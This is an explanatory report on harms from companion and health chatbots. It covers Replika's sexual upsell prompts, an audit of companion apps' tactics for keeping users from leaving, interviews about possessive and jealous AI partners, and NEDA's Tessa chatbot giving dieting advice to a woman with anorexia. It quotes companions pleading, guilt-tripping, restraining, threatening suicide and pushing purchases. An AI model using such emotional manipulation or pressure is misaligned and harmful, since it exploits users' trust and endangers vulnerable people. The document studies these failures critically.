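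The timing of the complaints is more informative than their number. They surged around September 2022, when Luka let companions send selfies, including erotic ones, and peaked that December, when Luka made erotic selfies available for male avatars too. They fell sharply after Luka restricted sexual features in early 2023, following action by Italy's data protection authority. Press coverage was hostile by then, which would normally produce more complaints, so the fall probably reflects a change in what the app was sending.

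Training may also have contributed. Afsaneh Razi, one of the Drexel researchers, thinks companies are probably training on their users' conversations without screening out harmful ones, and Kuyda has said Luka adjusted its model using user feedback. If users who enjoyed flirting voted for it, the model would have learned to flirt with everyone, including the person who wanted a brother. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button may have encouraged flattery in a similar way. Clinginess could spread the same way, but neither study tested this.

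Luka's restrictions also hurt users. *New Research Sheds Light on AI 'Companions'* (Iyer, 2025) describes research in which users found their companions suddenly cold after Luka removed erotic roleplay, and some reported heartbreak or depression. Luka restored the feature for selected users about a month later. Developers removing possessiveness from an existing companion face the same difficulty, since some users will be attached to the character as it is. They would do better to leave possessiveness out from the start.

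### Prompts to pay and the complaint to the FTC

In 93 of the 800 reviews, users complained that the chatbot started a romantic or sexual interaction and then asked for money to continue. At the seventh message, it offered one reviewer blurred lingerie pictures, saying it had "missed" the user. Replika's help page supports part of this, listing unblurred photos among the things subscribers get. The necklace exchange on Reddit followed a similar pattern with a smaller purchase.

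In January 2025, three American advocacy groups cited these sales prompts in a complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices. The Tech Justice Law Project (TJLP), Young People's Alliance and Encode asked the FTC to investigate Luka. TJLP (2025) accuses the company of advertising therapeutic benefits without clinical evidence, inventing testimonials, and designing the app to make users emotionally dependent on it. The complaint also alleges that companions suggested upgrading at especially emotional or sexual moments, according to Chow (2025) in *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint*. These are allegations by campaigners who want regulation, not FTC findings.

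The claims about advertising are easier to pursue than those about emotional dependence, because an invented testimonial is deceptive whatever its effect on anyone's feelings. Andrew Ferguson, who had just become the FTC's chairman, had argued a few months earlier that regulators should avoid "creating categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses". He was writing about targeted advertising, but the objection applies at least as well to an app that sells affection. A narrower case could avoid the objection by focusing on the moment when the app uses a companion that the user trusts as a friend to sell them something.

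Replika did not answer Chow's requests for comment. Kuyda had responded to earlier criticism by saying, "You just can't account for every single possible thing that people say in chat." That is a reasonable defence of some enabler failures, because users can phrase a dangerous idea in too many ways to anticipate. The defence is much weaker when a companion begs its user to stay or offers blurred photographs, since the user needn't have said anything unusual.

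By October 2025 Kuyda had stepped down as chief executive and become an adviser. She told Rödder that studies finding negative effects were "maybe" partly right and that responsibility lay with the founders of such apps. She also cited research in which Replika reduced loneliness and suicidal thoughts, and said that standards should come from the industry rather than legislation. Luka's record with its own controls is a poor argument for industry standards, because many reviewers had already tried the downvote button without success.

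The app has changed since the conversations in both studies. Replika's *Press & Research* says the company has rebuilt it from the ground up, and its current description in Apple's App Store advertises better memory, unprompted messages from the companion, and an AI that "doesn't keep you in". Better memory should help a companion remember that its user asked for a friend, but it could equally help a possessive companion remember whom the user had dinner with. The studies' data end in 2023, so they can't show which of these the new version does.

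## What companion apps say when a user tries to leave

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues sent 200 goodbyes to an earlier version of Replika, and 62 of its replies used a farewell tactic, an attempt to keep the user in the conversation. Replika's App Store description now advertises an AI that "doesn't keep you in". The researchers' paper, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), also covers five other apps and tests whether farewell tactics work on people.

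Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that 11 to 20 percent of users, depending on the data set, say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app, and that over half do so on some apps after longer conversations. The goodbye signals that the user is about to leave, and De Freitas points out that a company that earns money from engagement will be tempted to use that moment.

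### What six apps replied

GPT-4o played all the users in the sample that De Freitas and colleagues describe as "1,200 real farewells". It made small talk with a companion for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a stock line such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the answer. They did this 200 times per app, with a new account or a fresh conversation each time. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, they picked popular characters at random. Two of the researchers then read the replies and agreed on nearly every one.

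PolyBuzz used a farewell tactic in 59 percent of its replies, Talkie in 57 percent, Replika in 31 percent, Character.AI in 26.5 percent and Chai in 13.5 percent. The paper's headline figure of 37 percent comes from these five apps, which together used a tactic in 374 of 1,000 replies. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health and wellness, used none in 200 replies. Including it would lower the overall share to 31 percent.

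| Tactic | Example | Share of the 374 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21.1% |
| Pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 19.8% |
| Fear of missing out | "By the way I took a selfie today" | 15.5% |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13.4% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The companion carries on as before | 3.2% |

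The shares add up to more than 100 percent, presumably because some replies combined tactics.

Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressure. It differed from the other apps in both its purpose and its lack of paid extras, so comparing them cannot establish why the others pressure users to stay. Chai may be a more useful comparison for a commercial developer. It carried ads and sold add-ons, yet 86.5 percent of its replies contained no tactic to keep the user from leaving.

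The 37 percent also includes replies that vary widely in seriousness. Few people would call "You're leaving already?" manipulative if a friend said it. At most 129 in 1,000 replies pleaded with the user or pretended to hold them back. Those are harder to excuse, particularly after four exchanges of small talk in which the simulated users had done nothing to provoke them. Roose, by contrast, had spent an hour drawing confessions out of Bing's chatbot before it declared its love.

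### Whether the tactics work

To test whether such replies keep people talking, De Freitas and colleagues built their own companion, Jessie, on OpenAI's GPT-4. In May 2025, 1,161 adults agreed to chat with it for 15 minutes. They then saw a pop-up notice that the required time was over and had to pick one of three farewells. Jessie replied with either a plain goodbye or one of five tactics from the audit, assigned at random. The researchers did not test ignoring the goodbye. Participants could then press a button to end the conversation or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

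All five tactics kept people chatting longer than a plain goodbye did. Fear of missing out had by far the largest effect. When Jessie said it wanted to say one more thing before the participant went, people sent 3.60 further messages on average, compared with 0.23 after a plain goodbye. The widely reported claim that farewell tactics increase engagement up to 14-fold comes from this result. With the other four tactics, people sent roughly four to seven times as many messages as after a plain goodbye.

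The multiple makes the effect sound larger than it is, because almost nobody answers a plain goodbye. When the companion appealed to fear of missing out, users sent a little over three more messages and stayed about 80 seconds longer. Some of that increase comes from the chat format. A companion normally writes only after the user does, so anyone curious about what it had hinted at had to send at least one message to find out. The participants were also saying goodbye because a pop-up told them to after they finished a paid task, not because they needed to sleep or meet a friend.

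Another experiment, with 1,160 people, compared five minutes of prior chat with fifteen. Appeals to fear of missing out worked equally well after both, so they do not depend on a bond built up over weeks.

Participants also rated how curious, angry and guilty they had felt on reading Jessie's reply, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing the chat. De Freitas and colleagues used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate factor, such as a feeling. Curiosity explained part of the effect that fear-of-missing-out replies had on the number of messages and words people sent and the time they spent chatting. Anger explained part of every tactic's effect on messages and words, but not on time, which fits people sending a quick retort. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained a detectable part of the effects. In the group that chatted for 15 minutes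 in the later experiment, fear-of-missing-out replies raised curiosity from 52 to 68 points out of 100, while enjoyment stayed at about 57.

The researchers did not ask participants about politeness, though the transcripts suggest that they should have. Two of the researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had written back. About 43 percent of these participants answered politely, 31 percent continued out of curiosity and 15 percent reacted negatively. Three quarters said again that they were leaving. When the chatbot Jessie asked one participant "Don't I matter to you at all?", the participant assured Jessie that it had been more than enough. After Jessie pretended to grab another by the arm, that participant offered to come back after eight in the evening. Many of the extra messages were therefore polite second goodbyes.

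Guilt may matter more to users who are attached to a companion than to those talking to a stranger like Jessie. Knox and colleagues cite Replika users who felt guilt and shame about "abandoning" a companion by deleting it or leaving it idle. They also cite reports of companions that said they were hurt when this happened.

### Whether people want to quit or complain

In the last experiment, De Freitas and colleagues looked at how the tactics might harm a company. They showed 1,137 people a short exchange from a fictional app and asked how inclined they would be to stop using it and to speak badly of it. The table combines these ratings, out of 100, with the results from the people who talked to Jessie.

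| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Would quit | Would speak badly of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 45.6 | 35.5 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43.0 | 35.6 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 73.8 | 67.3 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60.2 | 52.0 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 47.9 | 39.2 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70.0 | 62.1 |

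Messages that used restraint or emotional neglect strongly put people off. Participants who read them were also more inclined to say the company deserved to be sued, although even restraint scored only 37 out of 100 on that question, compared with 17 for a plain goodbye. Messages that appealed to fear of missing out kept people longest and did the company no measurable harm.

De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation, which makes it especially pernicious. His own data are a little more hopeful, since participants rated messages that appealed to fear of missing out as more manipulative than a plain goodbye, though they didn't hold it against the app. A later summary in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) adds that curiosity influences people less when they perceive manipulative intent, so explaining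 the tactic to users might weaken it. However, all the ratings are about a hypothetical app, and people who say they would quit often don't.

### Sixteen relationships

Jessie's users had known it for 15 minutes at most, whereas Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, studied people who had been with a companion for between one month and two years. They interviewed 16 people who were 18 to 25 when the relationship began, ten of whom were still in it. Thirteen also shared chat excerpts in response to prompts about key moments, such as a bedtime conversation. Most had used companion apps, including Character.AI, Replika and Kindroid, but six had formed the relationship with a general-purpose assistant: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek or Grok.

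Chen and Hiniker group the companions' behaviour into three themes. One is manufactured intimacy, in which companions hurried the relationship along, agreed with everything and claimed to be real. One woman, who used Claude and Gemini, had been discussing a topic with her chatbot when it wrote an essay about it and thanked "my human partner" at the end. When she asked what it had written, it asked whether she would be willing, and she said yes. Another woman, who was travelling alone, sent her companion a photo of the place. It recommended a nearby Hunan restaurant and later said it had eaten there with colleagues on a business trip. She knew this was invented but still felt less lonely.

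The second theme is co-dependency. Companions asked users to look after them, promised to be there at all times and kept ending their messages with questions. When a student told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, it replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He stopped talking about his studies and asked why it was worried. Some of the evidence is ambiguous. When a Replika user said she wanted to go out and meet people, her companion told her that she should, and that until then she always had it. Chen and Hiniker treat this as a way of encouraging reliance, though a decent friend might say much the same.

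The remaining theme, violated boundaries, covers unwanted sexual talk, staged quarrels and possessive behaviour. On the app BIMOBIMO, one woman's AI boyfriend would angrily block her during arguments. She had to win him back, which used up her free daily messages, and then she had to pay for more.

### The dress and the notifications

Two of the women, both 21 and both users of Character.AI, describe possessive behaviour in the most detail.

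One user had begun a relationship with a character that another user had modelled on a mentally ill character in a book. She didn't know the book, and he seemed like a gentleman. After a while he began telling her that she looked like an idiot or was overreacting. When she said she was going to wear a dress to a party, he told her, "No, don't put on this dress. It doesn't look good," and said she would attract "viewers". He also kept turning scenes about dinner into sexual ones, even after she told him to stop and he apologised. When she finally tried to break up with him, he answered, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself."

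She did leave. She told Chen and Hiniker that the threat had scared her a lot even though he wasn't a real person, and that she was afraid to try such a relationship again. She was among the 13 who shared chat excerpts, but it is unclear from the paper whether those excerpts included the threat. If her account is accurate, this more plausibly counts as harm than anything in the experiments. A version of the character that accepted the break-up would have spared her the fright without taking away anything she valued. A fairly simple remedy would be to filter the companion's own messages for suicide threats.

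The other woman had a boyfriend as well as a companion. When she mentioned him, the companion acted jealous and asked why she had another man. She started calling him "my boy best friend", and the companion reacted a little better. When she travelled to her boyfriend's city, the companion sent notifications asking where she was and "why are you with a person and not me right now?", and telling her, "I could be better."

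She told the researchers that she "wasn't a very big fan" of this. She shared no excerpts, so her account rests on memory. It is also unclear whether she was worse off overall, because she made the trip and was still in the relationship with the companion when she spoke to them. But she had changed how she described her boyfriend to placate the companion, a mild form of what people do with jealous partners. Like Ani's notifications, these messages could arrive while she was with the person they were about.

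### Relationship-based deceptive patterns

Chen and Hiniker use these accounts to develop the idea of relationship-based deceptive patterns, a term that Hiniker, Chen and colleagues had used in a June 2026 workshop paper. A deceptive pattern, also called a dark pattern, is an interface design that steers people into acting against their own interests, such as a pre-ticked box. A relationship-based one uses people's urge to form relationships and look after them to get them to do something that serves the product instead of themselves. Such patterns are older than chatbots. Some pop-ups imply that a user who declines an offer is a disappointment, and in some children's apps a character presses the child to do something.

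A message that plays on the urge to care for someone is usually easy to recognize, but it is much harder to establish whether answering it serves the product at the user's expense. The quarrels on BIMOBIMO did so if the woman's account is right, because she paid to end fights with a character who kept blocking her. A follow-up question to someone who feels low could serve both the user and the product. One participant who used Grok said that talking more about his mood had made him feel better. The benefit became doubtful only when the companion asked for still more.

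### Whether profit explains it

Chen and Hiniker investigated how a profit motive might shape companions, and they conclude that companies design them to hold on to users. Their evidence does not establish this. It is mostly what companions wrote, which could come from a company's instructions, from training on users' reactions, from fiction in the training data or from whoever invented the character. De Freitas and colleagues, who audited far more replies, list how the behaviour arises as an open question.

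The suicide threat is the weakest evidence for the profit explanation, because a user had written a disturbed character and the model played him that way. The threat may have been unrelated to Character.AI's wish to keep a customer.

Models can also behave badly without being told to retain users. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) had ten models play companions in 1,300 invented scenarios, giving them only a description of the character. Another model played the user and steered each conversation towards one of the 13 harmful behaviours that Zhang and colleagues had found on Replika. The companion showed the behaviour in 9.8 percent of one-turn conversations and 28.1 percent of seven-turn conversations. Averaged over all lengths, the rate ranged from 3.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna to 43.2 percent for Qwen3-32B. The simulated users were trying to provoke harmful behaviour, so these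 rates don't apply to ordinary use, but the differences between models show that a developer's choice of model matters a great deal.

Liao and colleagues also stress that relationship harms persist in the five safest models, at 9.5 percent compared with 6.4 percent for other harms. Nearly all of that gap comes from companions that invented affairs. Without infidelity, the remaining relationship harms (disregard, control and manipulation) average about 6.5 percent, so these models seem to avoid possessiveness about as well as they avoid other harms.

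The audit of farewells also gives reason to doubt that companies designed these tactics for profit. A company that had carefully tuned its apps' replies to goodbyes would favour fear of missing out, which kept people longest and annoyed them least. The five apps used emotional neglect more often, although it drew the fewest further messages and made people want to quit. That looks more like a pattern the models learned than a strategy, unless the companies tracked only time spent and never compared the tactics.

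Profit better explains the parts of an app that a model does not write. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots* describes a companion app, Cute AI, that shows users a plea to stay and two buttons, "no problem" and "still leave cruelly". The example comes from researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American nonprofit, who compiled a list of 37 dark patterns in chatbots. Companies choose the labels on their buttons, whereas a language model can produce a plea that nobody intended. Companies also decide how many messages are free and whether a companion can send notifications. The jealous character on Character.AI could interrupt a visit to a boyfriend only because it could send notifications.

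A company can be responsible for behaviour it never planned if it learns of the behaviour and leaves it in place. After the audit came out, Character.AI told WIRED, for the article *Chatbots Play With Your Emotions to Avoid Saying Goodbye*, that it had not reviewed the audit and could not comment. Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz did not respond to WIRED's questions.

None of this shows how often companions behave as the interviewees described. Sixteen people volunteered through Reddit, Discord and the Chinese social network RedNote, and the researchers approached some of them because they had posted about their experiences. People whose companions had been pleasant and unremarkable would have had less reason to take part. The participants also chose which excerpts to share.

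A longer chat is not in itself an injury. Someone who stays another 80 seconds loses little time and may have liked what the app said. Delays are more serious if they happen every night at one in the morning, or if the app's pleading makes someone afraid to leave at all. De Freitas and colleagues did not follow anyone for long enough to find out whether this happens, and they name psychological harm and the effects on adolescents as questions for later research.

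### Letting people leave

The case for changing how companions respond to goodbyes holds whatever the motive behind those responses, because a companion can accept that a user is leaving without losing anything she values. Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions do so even when the user wants to end the relationship for good. They also propose that companions match the user's level of intimacy, as people do when they get to know each other gradually, and stop trying to raise it. They would have companions stop ending every message with a question and engage in sexual talk only with consent. 404 Media reports that researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology advise against simulated distress or guilt as a default response to a goodbye, and want users to be able to switch off a chatbot's social and emotional layers.

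Reminding users that they are talking to a machine would probably do less. Michal Luria, one of those researchers, told Karpas that nearly all users already know this, and that knowing does not change how they respond. The woman whose companion threatened suicide knew he was not real.

Developers could easily check how their apps respond to ordinary goodbyes. Software can recognise phrases such as "I'm about to take off now" without difficulty, and anyone can repeat the audit by sending an app 200 of them. Permanent goodbyes need more thought. According to *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026), no major companion platform has built a deliberate ending into its product, so relationships stop with silence or an unexpected change. One person Chen and Hiniker interviewed had decided to delete Replika after an exam, but her companion's farewell made her doubt the decision. When she logged in again several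 years later for the study, it told her it had missed her.

Knox and colleagues suggest borrowing from the Tamagotchi, the virtual pet of the 1990s. Some Tamagotchis grew up under their owner's care, found a partner and left. A companion could leave on a similarly happy note, so that a user who wants to stop need not feel that she is abandoning anyone. The app would have to ask, only once, whether she was leaving for good, because a user who was just going to bed would be upset to find her companion gone in the morning.

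## Tessa: the eating disorder helpline chatbot that gave dieting advice

Eating disorder researchers designed the chatbot Tessa to prevent these illnesses and tested it in a randomised trial. It was not a companion, and its makers had no interest in keeping users talking. After the trial, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American nonprofit, offered it free on its website. In May 2023 it gave weight-loss advice to a woman recovering from anorexia.

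### A scripted programme for women at risk

In 2018 NEDA funded a team that included Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, to find ways to reach people who never get treatment. The researchers already had an online prevention course, which worked better when a human moderator encouraged the participants. Moderators are expensive, so the team wanted a chatbot to do part of the moderators' job.

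*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how Tessa led women aged 18 to 30 through eight short conversations on subjects such as the thin ideal, exercise and critical comments. Tessa was rule-based, meaning it chose among replies that people had written in advance. An algorithm judged whether a user's message sounded positive, negative or unsure. The software came from X2AI, a company later renamed Cass.

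Although a chatbot of this kind cannot invent a diet, it also cannot understand unexpected answers. When Tessa asked early users when they had felt best about their bodies, one wrote, "When I was underweight and could see my bones." Tessa called it "awesome" that the user could recognise such a moment. According to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*, another user set the goal "Don't eat", and Tessa suggested a pat on the back. The team read 52,129 user comments and replaced most cheerful replies with neutral ones.

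*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* cites a similar exchange as evidence that Tessa was never truly rule-based. The algorithm made it a hybrid, but these failures look like scripting failures. Tessa's writers had expected a suitable answer, so it praised whatever the user typed.

For the trial, the researchers randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to Tessa or to a waiting list. Their average age was 21. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) gives these differences between the groups:

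| Outcome | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns about weight and shape | 0.20 lower with Tessa | 0.19 lower with Tessa |
| Overall eating disorder symptoms | 0.29 lower with Tessa | No significant difference |
| Odds of staying free of an eating disorder | 2.37 times as high | 2.13 times as high |
| Belief in the thin ideal, depression, anxiety | No significant difference | No significant difference |

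The first two rows are in standard deviations, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. The third row matters more because Tessa was meant to prevent the illness, but it is imprecise, and the six-month figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.26 to 3.59. The women on the waiting list got no programme in the meantime, so the trial can't show whether chatting with Tessa is better than reading the same material on a web page.

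### NEDA closes its helpline

NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022. The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) reports that Tessa was for visitors at risk of an eating disorder, not for people who seemed to have one already. Those people could contact NEDA's helpline, which had existed for more than 20 years. Chan and colleagues had given the helpline's details to women whose screening suggested they were ill.

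Nearly 70,000 people used the helpline in its last full year. About half a dozen paid staff ran it with 90 to 165 volunteers, many of whom had recovered from eating disorders. Contacts had more than doubled since the pandemic began, and more of them came from people who were suicidal or suffering abuse. Replies could take 6 to 11 days. The overworked staff formed a union, which became official on March 27, 2023. Four days later, NEDA told them it was closing the helpline and eliminating their jobs.

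Abbie Harper, one of the staff, called this "union busting, plain and simple" (Fortune, 2023), and the union filed a complaint with the federal labour board. NEDA denied any connection, citing a three-year review, the long waits and its legal liability for crisis calls. The timing is suspicious, but the waits were real, and nothing either side has published establishes NEDA's motive.

NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, later denied that Tessa had replaced the helpline. But in a recorded call on March 31, the chair of NEDA's board had told staff to expect "a transition to Tessa" around June 1. An email to volunteers announced a pivot to "AI-assisted technology" on the same day. People who would once have contacted the helpline now found a chatbot designed for women who were not yet ill.

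### What Tessa told Sharon Maxwell

The closure became national news in late May. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant in San Diego who was recovering from long-standing anorexia, tried Tessa. According to Upworthy Science's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders?*, she asked for healthy eating tips and whether she could lose weight safely "without engaging my eating disorder".

In Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Maxwell said Tessa told her that she could lose 1 to 2 pounds a week, and that she should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and 500 to 1,000 fewer than she burned. The advice reminded her of what she had heard at Weight Watchers when she was 10. Becker's Behavioral Health's *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down AI chatbot* adds that Tessa suggested using calipers to measure body fat, but also warned against rapid weight loss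 and recommended seeking professional advice.

Maxwell described the exchange on Instagram on May 29. NEDA at first dismissed her account, then deleted its statement when the evidence supported her, according to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023). NEDA took Tessa offline on May 30, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent it screenshots. The psychologist Alexis Conason had also tested Tessa. KSHB reported that when she told the chatbot she hated her body, it gave her advice on losing weight in a "healthy and sustainable way".

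Thompson said in The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023) that people and Tessa had exchanged 25,000 messages over the holiday weekend, and that Cass judged about 25 of them unhealthy. That is one in a thousand, but the total includes every greeting and every question about something else. Neither organisation published the more useful figure of how often Tessa gave such advice to people who asked about weight.

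Thompson also said that 5,200 people had used Tessa before that weekend without complaining to NEDA. But in October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorder charity, had sent NEDA screenshots of Tessa urging her to choose "healthy" snacks such as fruit over crisps. NEDA forwarded them to Cass, and the wording soon disappeared.

No news report identified a patient who followed Tessa's advice and became more ill, so the case documents a harmful reply but no resulting injury. Maxwell and Conason were testing the chatbot, and both recognised the danger at once. A less experienced user might not have complained.

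### How a scripted chatbot went off its script

NEDA first blamed "bad actors" for tricking the chatbot, but that explanation fits Maxwell's conversation poorly, since she had asked ordinary questions. In *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, Thompson told TheWrap that the arrangement with Cass left "zero opportunity for generative programming". She quoted Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, as saying that his company was still trying to work out how a closed system had given such advice.

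Fitzsimmons-Craft said that the advice was not in her team's programme and that she did not know how it got there. Weeks earlier, she had assured a reporter that Tessa could not "go off the rails".

Rauws then gave a different explanation. He said Cass had upgraded its systems in 2022 and added an "enhanced question and answer feature" that used generative AI, so Tessa could write new replies as well as choose from the script. He said the feature drew only on authoritative sources and attached disclaimers to its answers. The dieting advice almost certainly came from this feature, although Cass published no logs that would prove it. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* (Linardon, 2026) still calls the withdrawn chatbot rule-based, which is true of the version the researchers built but not of the one Maxwell used.

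Rauws says that NEDA's contract covered the upgrade, while Thompson says that nobody told NEDA about it and that NEDA would have refused it. Both could be true if the contract allowed upgrades in general terms.

They also disagree about the earlier warnings. Rauws says the 2022 snack advice came from the original script, which Fitzsimmons-Craft denies. He also says that NEDA reported a bad answer from the generative feature in early 2023 and that Cass fixed it. Thompson says she does not know what he is referring to. If Rauws is right, NEDA had seen the new feature fail months before Maxwell did, though it may not have known that a new feature had produced the answer.

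Even on the account most favorable to NEDA, it ran a chatbot for vulnerable people for months without noticing that the software had changed. The trial results no longer applied after the upgrade because the researchers had tested a different product. A few test questions about weight loss after each update would probably have exposed the problem, as Conason's single complaint about her body did.

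### Ordinary advice, wrong reader

Tessa gave Maxwell conventional dieting advice. Doctors told The Wall Street Journal that losing 1 to 2 pounds a week could be generally safe for people who need to lose weight for their health. A filter that looked for false or extreme statements would have allowed Tessa's advice, especially since Tessa also warned against rushing and suggested seeing a professional.

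The same advice affects a person with anorexia differently. She may already eat less than 2,000 calories a day, so the limit might not change her meals. But she is afraid of gaining weight, and an eating disorder charity has just confirmed her belief that she needs to limit her food and that losing weight is a reasonable aim. Tessa also recommended counting calories and regular weighing, which are already part of her illness.

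BBC News' *USA* (2023) cites the American Academy of Family Physicians, which warns that encouraging patients who struggle with weight stigma to lose more weight can lead to restricting, bingeing and purging, the cycle that endangers people with bulimia. Treatment teaches patients to eat regularly and to see how dieting keeps the disorder going, which is nearly the opposite of Tessa's advice.

Conason says there is no healthy way to encourage intentional weight loss, and Ostroff calls such language "fat-phobic" no matter who hears it. Many doctors would disagree, but the case against Tessa does not depend on who is right, because Maxwell had told it about her eating disorder and other users reported that it kept recommending diets after they told it about theirs.

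The danger of Tessa's advice depended on who read it, as with Replika's "just do your best" to a suicidal user. NEDA had an easier problem than Replika's maker, because everyone who opened Tessa was on an eating disorder website. A ban on all weight-loss advice would have deprived those visitors of very little, and Thompson said such advice was already against NEDA's policy. A general-purpose assistant has a harder task, since most people who ask it about dieting are not ill.

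### People with eating disorders try a language model

Knowing who the user is may still not be enough. For *Private Yet Social* (2024), Choi, Kim and colleagues built WellnessBot, a GPT-4 chatbot instructed to support people with eating disorders, and gave it to 26 women in online support communities for ten days. Half had a formal diagnosis and half had diagnosed themselves, but their average score on a standard symptom questionnaire was slightly above that of diagnosed patients.

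Each woman first wrote a plan with her goals, warning signs and coping strategies. The researchers checked these plans and had one participant remove the goal of losing weight. When a message matched a warning sign, the software retrieved that woman's coping strategies for the model to use. It also messaged her at nine in the evening to ask how things were going, unless she was already chatting.

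The women liked being able to talk without shame at any hour. One said friends confused binge eating with ordinary overeating, but WellnessBot did not. Another had listed stopping at the grocery store as a warning sign. When she went for a walk after a binge, the chatbot reminded her to avoid the store, and she did. Of the 25 women who answered, 20 rated it helpful or very helpful for their recovery, and 22 wanted to go on using such chatbots.

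Choi and colleagues also found replies that could make an eating disorder worse. WellnessBot congratulated a woman on losing weight since the day before, recommended a snack because it was low in calories, and identified a cookie as the only unhealthy item in a morning's food. It described "extreme hunger", which some people experience after severely restricting food, as a treatment strategy. It told a woman with anorexia, "You did a great job holding back", after she said she had stopped herself from eating more snacks.

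None of the women questioned these replies in the chats or in the interviews afterwards, although the researchers had warned them that the chatbot might give harmful advice. Many trusted it because it had learned from a lot of data. One assumed the data included the experiences of people who had recovered.

The woman whom WellnessBot praised for holding back also had one of the best outcomes in the study. It suggested that she talk to her husband, who offered to help and looked into hospitals. The couple began reading the chats together, and she decided to eat more. Her own account suggests that she was better off, though a simple count of good and bad replies would not show whether she was. The same suggestion without the praise would have been even better.

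The study had no comparison group, and Choi and colleagues don't report how common the harmful replies were. The improvement was on a questionnaire about how people see their illness, although Linardon describes it as a reduction in symptoms. The women felt more confident in treatment and less concerned about their condition. Less concern is an ambiguous result in people with serious eating disorders, particularly if a chatbot has been praising them for restricting food.

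### Trials of purpose-built chatbots

The strongest recent evidence of benefit comes from a trial of a scripted chatbot, ED ESSI. In *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025) tested it on 60 Australians waiting for eating disorder treatment. Half spent 30 minutes with the chatbot, which explained the effects of starvation, the cycle that maintains an eating disorder and the value of regular meals. The others got web pages on the same topics, which makes this a fairer comparison than the waiting list used in Tessa's trial.

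Over three months, eating disorder symptoms, depression and anxiety fell further in the chatbot group, with small to moderate effects. When clinics offered treatment, 28 of the 30 people in that group started it, compared with 21 of 30 in the other group. The trial was small, participants knew which group they were in, and it excluded people at high medical or psychiatric risk. Still, getting more people into treatment through a short conversation is close to what Tessa's designers had hoped for.

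The evidence for JEM, another scripted chatbot, is weaker. In *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada*, Sharp, Marini and colleagues report high satisfaction among 230 users and better mood right after the chatbot's exercises. These users chose to fill in a survey, while the chatbot had logged more than 8,000 sessions. The researchers did not measure eating disorder symptoms.

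Generative chatbots have less evidence to support them. Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth built for mental health care, reduced concerns about weight over eight weeks compared with a waiting list. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders* overstates this result, because the participants in that part of the trial were at high risk of an eating disorder but did not have an established one. Linardon wants independent replication and trials that compare such tools with another active treatment.

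Scripted chatbots remain the cautious choice for people who are already ill. The recovered patients and clinicians who helped design ED ESSI judged scripts safest, even though Tessa's early users had received scripted replies that badly mismatched what they wrote. Thompson said in 2023 that Tessa would stay offline until NEDA and the researchers had revalidated all its content. Three years later, Sharp and colleagues knew of no public relaunch. Washington University has since registered a trial of a different rule-based chatbot, Wysa, in 800 adults with eating disorders. The trial is due to finish in July 2029, according to BiotechHunter's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Optimization*.

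## Character.AI: pro-anorexia characters and a Texas teenager's decline

Tessa gave dieting advice that its designers had tried to prevent. On Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, some users created chatbots specifically to promote extreme dieting. The app is also the subject of a Texas lawsuit over a teenager who became seriously ill and survived.

### Who writes the characters

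Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had built chatbots at Google, founded Character.AI in November 2021. Maggie Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that users create most of its characters. A user gives a character a name, a description and an opening line, and can publish it for others to find. The company's own language model then writes the character's replies. The description works much like the system prompt that made Ani jealous, except that any member of the public can write it.

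A user may have created the character, but Character.AI's model generates its replies, including any diet advice. The company can therefore stop a dangerous character in two ways. It can remove the character, or it can train its model and filter the replies so that no character prescribes starvation, whatever its description.

The company told Futurism, the technology news site where Dupré works, that users create hundreds of thousands of characters a day. Its staff look for bad ones, act on users' reports, and use blocklists of forbidden terms. The terms of service prohibit glorifying self-harm, including eating disorders.

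### What Futurism found

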